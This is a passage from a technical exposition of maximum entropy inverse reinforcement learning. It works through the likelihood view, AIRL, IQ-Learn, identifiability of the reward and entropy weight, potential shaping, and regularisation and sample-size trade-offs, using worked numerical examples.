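Now replace each Q with the reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the recorded next states follow the transition probabilities, the value added at each step cancels, on average, the value subtracted at the next. Only the rewards and the value of the starting state s₀ survive:

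L(θ) = θ · μ_D − V(s₀)

A small increase in a reward weight raises V(s₀) in proportion to the policy's total of that feature, so the gradient of L is μ_D − μ(π), which is the step in the loop. L also equals −g(θ), which is why the lowest log loss is 1.040, the entropy of the most random policy that matches the commuter. For other values of α, the log-likelihood is the expression for L divided by α, which changes only the size of the step.

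When γ is below 1, L is not a true log-likelihood, because discounting multiplies the log-probability of the action at step t by γ^t. This makes no difference for the commuter, whose only choice comes at the start.

Economists derived the same model from different assumptions. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person always takes the best option, but each option's payoff includes a random shock that the economist cannot see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution of scale one and mean zero, the choice probabilities and value equations are identical to those above with α = 1. Kang concludes that records of states and actions cannot distinguish a person who randomises from one who responds to hidden shocks. John Rust published a nested algorithm for fitting such models in 1987, two decades before maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

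### Neural-network rewards and small samples

The likelihood is still well defined if a neural network r_θ(s) replaces the weighted sum of features. The gradient keeps its form, with the derivative of the network's output, ∇r_θ(s), in place of φ(s). However, a matching policy is no longer guaranteed to earn the demonstrator's true return, because a network has no fixed features to match. At best, training matches the averages of ∇r_θ at the final weights, and ∇r_θ itself changes during training.

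Most networks end in a linear layer, so a fully trained policy matches the demonstrator on that layer's inputs. The two then earn equal returns under the learned reward, but their returns under the true reward can differ unless it is also a weighted sum of those inputs. The likelihood is also no longer concave in θ, so the loop can settle on suboptimal weights. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge that the maximum entropy justification no longer applies, but say that nonlinear rewards still seem to work well in practice.

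The two views can give different results on a small sample even when the reward is linear, because the cancellation in L holds only if the recorded outcomes match the transition probabilities. Suppose the commuter headed for the park on five of ten recorded mornings and the gate happened to be open all five times, which has about a one in three chance. Her recorded greenery is then 0.45. Matching it requires a policy that heads for the park on 62.5% of mornings, with a gap of 1.67 between the weights. The likelihood of her actions is highest for a policy that heads there on 50% of mornings, with a gap of 0.96, because she did not choose whether the gate was open. The difference shrinks as more mornings are recorded.

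### Avoiding the repeated planning

Each update of θ requires solving the soft Bellman equations again. In Heim's example of ships on a 100 by 100 grid with four headings, each gradient sums over 40,000 state-action pairs. A robot arm has continuous positions, and usually no one can write down its transition probabilities.

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaced the exact solution with samples. It used the 2008 model, in which a trajectory τ has probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is its return and Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all trajectories. Computing Z is the slow part. The paper estimates Z by drawing trajectories from a controller with known probabilities q(τ) and weighting each by exp(R(τ))/q(τ). The second term of the gradient becomes a weighted average over these samples. For instance, if the controller takes a route on 10% of runs but the route has a probability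 of 50% under the current reward, each of those runs counts five times.

Such estimates are poor when the controller rarely visits the trajectories that matter. The best controller for this purpose would be soft-optimal for the current reward. Finn and colleagues therefore improved the controller a little after each reward update, and used all the samples so far to update the reward. They also had to add the demonstrations to small batches of samples, because otherwise the objective often became unbounded. Their method learned tasks on a real robot, such as placing a dish gently in a rack, from human demonstrations and without hand-designed features. Like the 2008 model, it wrongly treats lucky outcomes as choices in random environments.

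Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, dispenses with Z altogether. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

The policy's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − ln π(a|s), so the policy is trained to maximise f plus its own causal entropy. Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the policy, and neither has to converge before the other is updated. If training reaches the ideal end point, the policy equals the demonstrator's, the classifier outputs one half everywhere, and f equals ln π, or Q − V. An earlier proposal classified whole trajectories, but Fu and colleagues found that it learned very poorly because its estimates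 had high variance.

The soft advantage, Q − V, is risky to use as a reward. For the commuter model it is ln 0.5 for heading for the park and ln 0.25 for each street. If the park closed for good, a program maximising this reward plus causal entropy would still head for the park on half of mornings. If the reward were for greenery itself, the program would treat all three routes alike. Fu and colleagues therefore write f as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is the reward and the rest is a **potential shaping** term, a difference of state values that leaves the policy unchanged. They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic and the states are sufficiently connected. The proof assumes that training reaches its optimum, which Gleave and Toyer point out is not guaranteed.

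Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the contest between policy and reward by learning Q directly. Any Q determines V through the log-sum-exp, and with it the policy. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation also gives a reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Every Q is therefore the solution for some reward, so no inner loop is needed. IQ-Learn maximises a single objective, concave in Q, which is the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions minus a penalty on the reward. With continuous actions the log-sum-exp takes too much computation, so Garg and colleagues also train a separate policy.

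Kang shows that adding any function of the state to Q changes neither the policy nor the unpenalised objective, so the penalty alone determines which reward the method recovers. In the commuter's case, a Q of 0.69 for heading for the park and zero for everything else reproduces the most random matching policy. This Q implies a reward of 0.69 for setting off towards the park and zero for being there.

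### Methods in 2025 and 2026

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) still uses the basic gradient, with a term that keeps θ small. For larger problems, AIRL and IQ-Learn are now baselines, and much recent work tries to shorten or remove the alternation between reward updates and policy updates. Single-loop maximum likelihood methods, for example, make only one or a few policy improvements per reward update.

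*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that never updates a policy against a reward. The method first trains a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, to imitate the demonstrator. This model gives the slope of ln π with respect to the action, which under the soft-optimal rule equals the slope of Q divided by α. The method then recovers Q from these slopes, computes V, and obtains the reward from Q and V as IQ-Learn does.

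On a simulated kitchen task, this took 1.9 hours including the diffusion model, compared with 9.6 for AIRL and 13.7 for IQ-Learn. Across six tasks, the average correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. But adding a constant to every action value in a state doesn't change the slopes, so the constant can't be recovered from them. Chen and colleagues set it mainly by keeping the implied rewards small, so the method still relies on a preference for small rewards where the demonstrations don't determine the reward.

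Kang describes an estimator that fills the gap by explicitly assuming that the reward of one action in each state is already known. It fits Q to the demonstrator's choices and to the soft Bellman equation for that action together, without nested planning. If the assumption is right, the data determine the other rewards in the states the demonstrator visited.

*BiCQL-ML* (2025) explains that when the reward and Q are learned in separate networks, the likelihood depends on the reward only through Q, so its gradient with respect to the reward is zero while Q is held fixed. The method instead fits the reward network to the soft advantage, which brings back the problem of the locked gate.

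Another option is to plan in advance. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) train a policy to reach any goal state before it sees a demonstration. Inferring the reward then means inferring the goal. The probability of a goal is proportional to its prior probability times exp(R(τ))/Z, with a separate Z for each goal. They prove that an earlier method that ignored Z can infer the wrong goal, because some goals are easier to reach than others. Their derivation sets α to 1, which they say loses no generality.

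## When the entropy weight changes the answer and when it only changes the units

Many of the methods described so far set α to 1, and Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach say that this loses no generality. That is true if the reward can take any size, because α then only sets the units in which we measure it. If something limits the reward's size, a different α can produce a different policy.

### Scaling the reward and α together

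Take a reward r(s,a), an entropy weight α, and the Q and V that solve the soft Bellman equations for them. Now multiply both the reward and α by the same positive number c. The new solution is cQ and cV, as we can check by substitution:

1. cα ln Σ_a exp(cQ(s,a)/(cα)) = c × α ln Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α) = cV(s)
2. c r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) cV(s′) = cQ(s,a)
3. π(a|s) = exp((cQ(s,a) − cV(s))/(cα)) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

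Lines 1 and 2 are the soft Bellman equations for the scaled problem. They have only one solution when γ is below 1, so cQ and cV must be that solution. In line 3, c cancels, which leaves the original policy.

Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) give a shorter proof in *TRAIL-IRL*, starting from the objective, which is expected return plus α times causal entropy. Multiplying both the reward and α by a positive constant c multiplies this sum by c for every policy, so the same policy remains optimal.

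For example, suppose a demonstrator chooses between two actions and picks the better one 88.1% of the time. The softmax gives the better action a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−gap/α)), where the gap is the difference in reward, so the gap must be twice α.

| α | Reward gap that fits 88.1% | Probability of the better action if the gap stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 88.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 62.2% |

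The three fitted gaps predict the same behaviour, so recording more choices cannot distinguish them. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the problem as being unable to tell a highly rational agent playing for low stakes from a highly irrational one playing for high stakes.

We have already described the same model of the commuter in two sets of units. With rewards of 2 for the park and −1 for each street, a gap of 3, she heads for the park on half of mornings if α is about 3.1. When we fitted her weights with α = 1, the gap was 0.96. The model is the same because the ratio of the gap to α is the same in both cases.

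### Why feature matching cannot determine α

Doubling every weight in θ gives another linear reward, twice as large, so any policy that is soft-optimal for θ at α = 1 is also soft-optimal for 2θ at α = 2. Changing α therefore changes the weights we report but not the set of available policies or which one fits best.

The original constrained problem leads to the same conclusion. Its constraint, μ(π) = μ_D, doesn't contain α, and putting α in front of the causal entropy only multiplies the objective by a positive constant, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal. The multipliers that enforce the constraint scale in proportion to α.

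One might still hope to estimate α from the data by treating β = 1/α as one more parameter and maximising the likelihood. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, derive the slope of the log-likelihood L that such an estimate would use. Without their extra terms for each demonstrator's biases, the derivation is:

1. The policy depends on β and θ only through their product, u = βθ.
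2. The slope of L in u is μ_D − μ(π), as in the ordinary algorithm with α = 1.
3. By the chain rule, the slope in θ is β(μ_D − μ(π)), and the slope in β is θ · (μ_D − μ(π)).

The slope in β is the feature gap weighted by the current reward weights, which is the demonstrator's return minus the model's return under the current reward. If the demonstrator's return is higher, increasing β improves the fit. Once the features match, the two returns are equal and the slope is zero at any β.

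Before the features match, the slope in β is usually nonzero, even though the data contain no information about β. After one update in the commuter example, the weights are 0.12 and −0.12 and the feature gaps are 0.092 and −0.092, so the slope is 0.022. A larger product βθ would fit the data better, but scaling up θ would achieve this just as well as increasing β.

A program that updates both θ and β will still stop somewhere and report a value for β. With equal and very small steps, β² and the squared length of θ grow at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes from its starting value. The commuter's walks then give the following results if both weights start at zero:

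| Starting β | Final β | Final weights | Mornings heading for the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.53, −0.53 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.42, −0.42 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.01 | 0.16, −0.16 | 50% |

The final β depends far more on the starting guess than on the commuter's choices. More data wouldn't help. Zhu and colleagues show that, with suitably centred features, there is exactly one direction in which the expected log-likelihood has no curvature at the true parameters, the joint scaling of the reward and α.

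### What makes α a real choice

All of this assumes that the reward can grow or shrink to compensate for α. There are several common situations in which it can't.

The simplest way to determine the entropy weight α is to use a known reward. If we knew that the commuter's rewards were 2 and −1, only an α of about 3.1 would explain her walks. The same condition applies to systems that learn from people's judgements of alternatives, the subject of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Estimating a person's rationality coefficient requires a calibration reward, a case where the researcher already knows what the person values.

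Knowing one reward weight isn't always enough to determine α. Suppose the commuter's weight on traffic is known to be −1. Her policy depends only on the gap between her two weights, so for every α, a greenery weight of 0.96α − 1 fits her observed policy.

A bound on the reward also matters, because a high α may require weights that the bound rules out. If both of the commuter's weights must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, the largest gap between them is 0.4. At α = 1, the model can then predict her going towards the park on no more than 40% of mornings. It can reproduce the observed 50% only if α is about 0.41 or less.

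A penalty on large reward weights has a similar but softer effect. Matching the same behaviour at a higher α takes larger reward weights, which increases the penalty and favours a looser match.

In Bayesian methods, a prior over rewards serves the same purpose as the penalty. A prior that assigns a higher probability to a reward weight of 1 than to a reward weight of 100 has a built-in scale, and α determines how random the behaviour is at that scale. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods require their designers to specify β.

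When several demonstrators share one reward, we can't rescale it separately for each of them. Suppose one person picks the better of two actions 88.1% of the time and another picks it 73.1% of the time. The reward gap between the actions must be twice the first person's α and equal to the second person's α, so the second α is double the first. The data determine that ratio, although we can still multiply the reward and both α's by the same positive constant without changing the predicted choices.

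Finally, α matters if someone reuses the learned reward with a different entropy weight. In the two-action example, the gaps of 1, 2 and 4 fit the record equally well when each is paired with its own temperature. At α = 1, they give the better action probabilities of 73.1%, 88.1% and 98.2%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) explains the same dependence in a softmax model, where enlarging the assumed reward makes the demonstrator seem more reliable unless the modeller readjusts β. The scale of the reward makes no difference to a planner that only maximises return.

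### The limits for a fixed reward

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that, for a single choice with a fixed reward, the softmax gives all actions equal probability at β = 0 and approaches choosing only the best actions as β grows without limit.

For sequences of choices, the policy becomes deterministic as the entropy weight α approaches zero if every state has a single best action, but Zhu and colleagues point out that some randomness may remain where actions tie.

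How the policy breaks such ties depends on the choices available later. In the earlier example, two of the three equally good routes from A to B share their first road. Without discounting, the choice at the later fork adds α ln 2 to the value of that road. The softmax divides this by α, leaving ln 2, so the shared road is twice as likely as the separate one at every positive α. Its probability therefore remains two thirds as α approaches zero.

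As α grows, the reward becomes negligible beside the entropy, and the policy approaches the one that maximises causal entropy alone. If every state has n actions, then with zero reward every state has value α ln n/(1 − γ), and the policy is uniform. If the number of actions varies between states, the policy can favour actions that keep more choices open. Even if the three routes had very different rewards, a large enough α would bring the shared road's probability close to two thirds.

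### Scale and potential shaping

Even if we know α and have a perfect record of the policy, the reward is still not unique. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with a policy π are exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where v can be any list of numbers, one for each state. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives this formula directly, with v as the value function V. For the converse, substitute the formula back into the equation for V. The v terms for the later states cancel, leaving α ln Σ_a π(a|s) plus v(s). The logarithm is zero because the probabilities add up to one, so v is indeed the value function of the reward we built from it.

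Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The n missing numbers are the values in v. Zhu and colleagues observe that if α is also unknown, we need n + 1.

The terms in v are potential shaping. Virk and colleagues call the ambiguity in v additive and the ambiguity of scale multiplicative. Fixing α leaves v free, and we can still scale the reward and α together after fixing a rule for choosing v.

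Choosing features often reduces the shaping ambiguity, because most shaping terms aren't weighted sums of the chosen features. In the commuter example, adding 10 to both weights is a form of shaping that the features still allow. Rewarding her for being at home, and adjusting the rewards on the routes to compensate, would need a feature that the model doesn't have. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features never removes the scale ambiguity.

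Scaling the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged in any environment, as long as α is scaled by the same factor. Shaping requires no change to α, but it can alter the optimal policy if the environment's transition probabilities or discount factor differ from those in the shaping formula.

### Recovering the reward from several environments

Shaping is possible because an action's value combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows. We can separate the two by observing people who have the same reward but weigh the future differently.

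Suppose a person can take a reward of x now or wait one step for a reward of y, and nothing else has any reward. The log-odds of taking x now are (x − γy)/α. If γ is 0.9 and the person takes x 55% of the time, the log-odds are 0.2 and we have one equation with two unknown rewards:

x − 0.9y = 0.2α

A second person with the same rewards and the same α, but with γ = 0.5, takes x 73.1% of the time. This gives log-odds of 1, and so

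x − 0.5y = α

Together, the equations give x = y = 2α. Both rewards are 2 at α = 1 and 4 at α = 2. With the second discount factor, we can tell that the rewards are equal, but their size still depends on α.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version, which assumes that α is known. They consider two decision problems with the same states, actions and reward, but different discount factors or transition probabilities. The reward is unique up to a constant if every shaping term possible in both problems is a constant. They call such a pair **value-distinguishing**. The condition usually holds when actions differ enough in their effects on the next state. The remaining constant can't affect the policy, because it adds the same amount to the value of every action.

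The theorem still depends on the assumption that α is known, because multiplying the reward and a shared α by c leaves the policy unchanged in both problems. Adding more problems with the same α would not change this.

The result also assumes that the policies are known exactly. If the two problems are too similar, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the solution. If the second person in the example had a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5, then at α = 1 an error of 0.01 in one of the log-odds would change the estimate of y by 1. Cao and colleagues warn that in practice it is often crucial for the equations to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data stay small in the solution.

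A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. A demonstrator with one step left considers only the immediate reward and any known final reward, while one with more steps left also considers the rewards in between. If the reward doesn't change over time, comparing choices made at different distances from the deadline can reveal the reward.

Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator can reach every state by a common time and the available action sequences produce sufficiently varied patterns of visits. The result extends earlier work by Kim and colleagues on deterministic problems. If the demonstrator in such a problem can stay put in the starting state and reach every other state within d moves, d + 1 steps are enough. But estimating a policy that changes with the time remaining requires many separate runs in practice.

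Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that can also depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. When the commuter heads for the park, she finds the gate open 80% of the time. Adding 1 to her reward when the gate is open and subtracting 4 when it is locked would not change the expected reward of heading for the park. Skalse and Abate prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to this kind of redistribution and potential shaping.

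In the original environment, neither ambiguity affects how the reward ranks policies by expected return. Skalse and Abate show that observing ordinary optimal behaviour gives a weaker guarantee, because in all but the smallest problems two rewards can have the same optimal actions but rank the other policies differently.

They also show that using the wrong α preserves the ranking, because it only multiplies the learned reward by a positive factor, apart from the existing ambiguities. The guarantee fails if the demonstrator's behaviour departs from the soft-optimal model in any other way.

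A change of environment removes the guarantee too. Suppose the gate is now locked on 21% of mornings instead of 20%. The change to the commuter's rewards, which previously averaged out to zero, now lowers the expected reward of heading for the park by 0.05. If we had added 100 and subtracted 400 instead, it would fall by 5. Both versions are consistent with the old walks, so even a small change in how often the gate is locked can reverse the learned preference.

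Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in the transition probabilities. It can also happen after any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state. These results describe the worst case among all rewards that fit the demonstrations, so a particular learned reward may still transfer well. They don't contradict the theorem on two environments, because that theorem assumes demonstrations from both environments and a reward that doesn't depend on the next state.

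### A convention that makes α unique

We can still assign one reward and one α to each policy if we agree on a convention. Zhu and colleagues use two rules:

- In every state, the rewards of the available actions average to zero.
- Across all states and actions, the root-mean-square reward is 1.

Both averages can use any fixed positive weights, and we use equal ones. We start with any reward and α that fit, then add the shaping term that makes the average reward in each state zero. Exactly one v does this, up to its sign convention. We then divide the resulting reward and α by that reward's root mean square. Neither step changes the policy.

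To see why the result is unique, suppose two pairs that obey the rules, (r, α) and (r̃, α̃), give the same policy. By the formula in Cao and colleagues' theorem, r/α and r̃/α̃ can differ only by a shaping term. Both scaled rewards average to zero in every state, so this term must be zero and r/α = r̃/α̃. Since r and r̃ have the same size, α = α̃ and therefore r = r̃.

In the two-action example, a gap of g becomes rewards of g/2 and −g/2, whose root mean square is g/2. All three fitted pairs in the first table therefore become rewards of 1 and −1 with α = 1. For a demonstrator who picks the better action 73.1% of the time, the rewards are the same but α = 2.

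The convention fails only for a demonstrator who chooses uniformly at random in every state. The centred reward is then zero, so we can't rescale it to have size 1, and any α fits because the demonstrator is indifferent between all the actions.

Virk and colleagues use a similar rule for two-player zero-sum games. They assume a length for θ, estimate the ratio θ/α from the players' choices by least squares, and use the assumed length to separate θ from α. If the assumed length is double the true one, the estimated temperature α is also double, but the relative sizes of the weights are still right. In a simulation with a true length of 5 and a true temperature of 2, the error in the direction of θ stayed low as they varied the assumed length from a tenth to ten times the correct value.

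An α obtained this way is relative to the chosen reward scale, so it doesn't by itself measure how rational a demonstrator is. The values for two demonstrators can be meaningfully compared if the same scale applies to both.

### The same convention in economics

Economists encountered this problem in dynamic discrete choice, the framework Rust used in 1987 to model how a manager decides when to replace bus engines. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) writes the payoff from an action as r(s,a) + ε_a, where ε_a is the hidden shock.

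The person chooses the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε_a. If the shocks ε_a follow a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, then to someone who can't see them, the choices follow a softmax of Q/σ, so σ plays the role of α. Multiplying all the rewards and shocks by ten doesn't change which action has the largest total, so σ, like α, can't be determined from the data.

The usual solution is to set σ to 1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise sets the temperature to 1 and describes this as standard in both fields. Rewards are then in units of the scale of the unobserved shocks. A Gumbel distribution of scale 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a reward difference of 1 is about 0.78 standard deviations of a shock.

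Kang's equivalence result also sets the mean of the shocks to zero. This matters much less than the scale, because changing the mean adds the same constant to every payoff and does not affect the choices.

A known price lets us express the entropy weight in dollars. Suppose the fitted model puts the cost of a new engine at 10 units, and the company's accounts put it at $5,000. If the manager weighs costs in dollars, one unit is worth $500, and so is the entropy weight σ. We could not have found this dollar value from the replacement decisions alone.

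## Fit against randomness when the match is not exact

The choice of α changes the policy if something limits the size of the reward. There is good reason to impose such a limit, because we estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from finite data, and a policy that matches those estimates exactly also fits their sampling error.

Suppose the commuter heads for the park on exactly half of mornings in the long run. A record of ten mornings has only about a 25% chance of containing exactly five trips to the park, so about three times out of four, matching the record exactly gives the wrong frequency. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007) point out in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* that sample averages almost never equal the true expectations, so the true distribution itself fails the constraints. They were modelling where plant and animal species live,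 often from a hundred records or fewer. Some of their features recorded only whether a variable such as temperature was above a threshold. With a feature for every threshold, exact matching gives zero probability to every temperature missing from the sample.

### A tolerance on the match is a price on the weights

The usual remedy is to let each feature miss its recorded average by a small amount ε_j:

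maximise αH(π) subject to |μ_j(π) − μ_D,j| ≤ ε_j for every feature j

Each feature now has two constraints, one against falling too low and one against rising too high. Give them the multipliers u_j and v_j, neither of which can be negative:

1. Together they add u_j(μ_j(π) − μ_D,j + ε_j) + v_j(μ_D,j + ε_j − μ_j(π)) to the objective.
2. With θ_j = u_j − v_j, this equals θ_j(μ_j(π) − μ_D,j) + ε_j(u_j + v_j).
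3. We minimise over the multipliers, and for a given θ_j the smallest possible u_j + v_j is |θ_j|.

The problem is therefore to choose the θ that minimises

max_π [αH(π) + θ · (μ(π) − μ_D)] + Σ_j ε_j|θ_j|

The ordinary algorithm minimises only the first part. The tolerance adds a penalty of ε_j for each unit of weight on feature j, so a weight stays at exactly zero if the policy can keep that feature within its tolerance without it. The penalty also keeps the weights finite, which is why a tolerance of 0.05 gave a weight of 3.04, not infinity, for the demonstrator who always took the action worth 2.

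Dudík and colleagues derive the first three rows of the table below for a single probability distribution. The same argument works for policies if we write them as occupancy measures.

| Rule for the mismatch μ(π) − μ_D | Equivalent rule for the weights θ |
|---|---|
| Each feature within ε_j | Charge of Σ ε_j\|θ_j\| |
| Whole list within a distance ε | Charge of ε times the length of θ |
| Charge of (length of mismatch)²/2c | Charge of c(length of θ)²/2 |
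| Charge of B times the length of the mismatch | Length of θ at most B |

The tolerance should be large enough that the true expectations probably satisfy the constraints. For k features with values between 0 and 1 and n independent samples, Dudík and colleagues use ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true expectations then satisfy the constraints. With 22 features, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.058. Doubling the number of features raises ε only to 0.061, while quadrupling the number of samples halves it. In a record of behaviour, each sample is a whole trajectory, because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other.

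With this tolerance, the fitted distribution's average log loss exceeds that of any distribution of the same exponential form with weights θ* by at most 2ε Σ|θ*_j|. The guarantee is strongest when small weights can describe the true distribution well.

### Where the match gives way

Return to the demonstrator who picks the better of two actions 88.1% of the time, and suppose the reward gap may not exceed 1. Let p be the model's probability of the better action. By the last row of the table, the model maximises

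αH(p) − |p − 0.881|

Starting from p = 0.5, increasing p improves the match at a constant rate of 1 per unit. It also lowers the weighted entropy at a rate of α ln(p/(1 − p)) per unit, which rises as the policy becomes less random. At p = 0.881, where the match is exact, the log-odds are 2 and this rate is 2α. The policy therefore reaches an exact match only if α is at most 0.5. For a larger α, p stops where α ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.

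| α | Reward gap | Probability of the better action | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.365 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.365 |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.432 |
| 2 | 1 | 62.2% | 0.534 |

Between the first two rows, α changes only the units of the reward. From the second row on, the gap cannot grow further, and a larger α makes the predictions worse.

### A distance between behaviours minus entropy

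Ho and Ermon showed that every convex penalty on the reward leads to a trade-off of this kind. In their setting each state-action pair can have its own reward r(s,a), and ψ(r) is the penalty. They write the problem in costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, the derivation is:

1. Choose r to minimise max_π [αH(π) + Σ r ρ_π] − Σ r ρ_D + ψ(r), where ρ_π and ρ_D are the occupancy measures of the policy and the demonstrator, and the sums run over states and actions.
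2. Causal entropy is concave in ρ_π, the valid occupancy measures form a closed, bounded and convex set, and ψ is convex. We can therefore swap the order of the minimum over r and the maximum over π.
3. For a fixed π, the best r maximises Σ r(ρ_D − ρ_π) − ψ(r). Call that maximum d(ρ_π, ρ_D).
4. The policy therefore minimises d(ρ_π, ρ_D) − αH(π).

The distance d is the most by which the demonstrator's expected return can exceed the policy's under any reward, after subtracting the penalty on that reward. With no penalty, any difference in behaviour makes d unlimited, so the occupancy measures must match exactly and α has no effect on the policy. If the reward must be a weighted sum of features with a weight vector of length at most 1, d is the Euclidean distance between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the policy's, which Abbeel and Ng's method reduces.

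Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning, uses a penalty that adapts to the demonstrations. With this penalty, d measures how well the best possible classifier can distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. Up to a constant, d equals the **Jensen–Shannon divergence**, which is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences of the two occupancy measures from their average. The KL divergence of one distribution from another is the extra log loss from forecasting with the second when the first is true.

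The Jensen–Shannon divergence responds to α differently from a bound on the reward. For the demonstrator who picks the better action 88.1% of the time, minimising the divergence minus α times entropy gives a policy that picks it 88.0% of the time at α = 0.001, 83.9% at α = 0.1, 71.3% at α = 0.5 and 64.1% at α = 1. Every positive α moves the policy away from an exact match because the divergence is almost flat there, so a small departure increases it very little. The absolute difference |p − 0.881| instead has a sharp corner at the match.

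The general objective is still a common starting point. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) keep the entropy and the reward penalty but compare whole distributions of returns, whereas Ho and Ermon compare only averages.

### When the bias is worth its gain in variance

A large α biases the policy towards randomness, but it can still improve predictions from a short record by limiting how much chance variation in that record affects the policy. To see when, suppose we record only a few choices by the same demonstrator and fit a reward gap no larger than 1. The table gives the model's log loss, averaged over future choices and over all the records we might have seen.

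| α | Highest probability the model can give | 5 recorded choices | 10 recorded choices | Unlimited record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 0.469 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.400 | 0.383 | 0.365 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.451 | 0.438 | 0.432 |

Despite its bias, α = 1 predicts better than α = 0.25 with five choices, but it predicts worse with ten, and more data cannot remove the bias. The middle row does best only because its ceiling happens to equal the demonstrator's true rate, which we wouldn't know in practice. With no limit on the gap, the expected loss is infinite for both five-choice and ten-choice records, because an exact match gives the other action zero probability when the demonstrator picks the better action every time. This happens in 53% of five-choice records and 28% of ten-choice records.

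Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for rewards that are weighted sums of k features with bounded weights. Their bound on the KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learned policy's has two parts. One is the bias, the divergence that would remain with unlimited data. The other comes from sampling and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Quadrupling the data therefore quarters the sampling part, whereas it only halved earlier bounds, which shrank as 1/√n.

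If transitions are deterministic and some reward within the bound explains the demonstrator, the sampling part is close to k/(2n) for large n. The example has one feature, so k/(2n) gives an extra loss of 0.10 for five choices and 0.05 for ten. The actual figures for α = 0.25 are 0.103 and 0.055. The bias at α = 1 is 0.067, and 1/(2n) falls to that level between seven and eight choices, which is consistent with the crossover in the table.

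The log loss term k/2n doesn't depend on the entropy weight α. The squared error in the reward weights, measured by the curvature of the objective, is about αk/n, and converting it into log loss divides it by α. Raising α therefore reduces the variance mainly when the bound on the reward starts to constrain the fit, which is also when bias appears. For a fixed reward, a very small α makes the demonstrator's behaviour nearly deterministic, which increases the number of demonstrations needed before the 1/n rate applies.

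Random transitions add more noise, as the commuter's gate did. Maximising the likelihood of the actions avoids this noise, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this problem is generally not convex when transitions are random. Their results are purely theoretical, and they leave open whether any practical algorithm can be both efficient to run and statistically optimal in that case.

The limited experimental evidence in Ho and Ermon's paper fits this account. They reported a statistically significant benefit from an entropy term on a simulated reaching task with only four demonstrations, and they used no entropy term on their other tasks.

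### Errors in the policy become errors in the reward

A good policy is not always enough, since we may want the reward itself. As Cao and colleagues proved, every reward consistent with a policy has the form α ln π(a|s) plus a shaping term. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, turn this formula into an estimator:

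1. Fit a policy to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood, with an optional penalty on complexity.
2. Multiply its logarithm by α.
3. Add the shaping term that makes the mean-square reward as small as possible, averaging over the states and actions the demonstrator visits.

The third step is an orthogonal projection, which can't increase the mean-square error. The squared error in the reward is therefore at most α² times the squared error in the log-policy. For example, if we estimate the probability of the worse action as 10% when it is really 11.9%, its log-probability is off by 0.176. Before the projection, the reward for that action is off by 0.09 at α = 0.5 and by 0.35 at α = 2.

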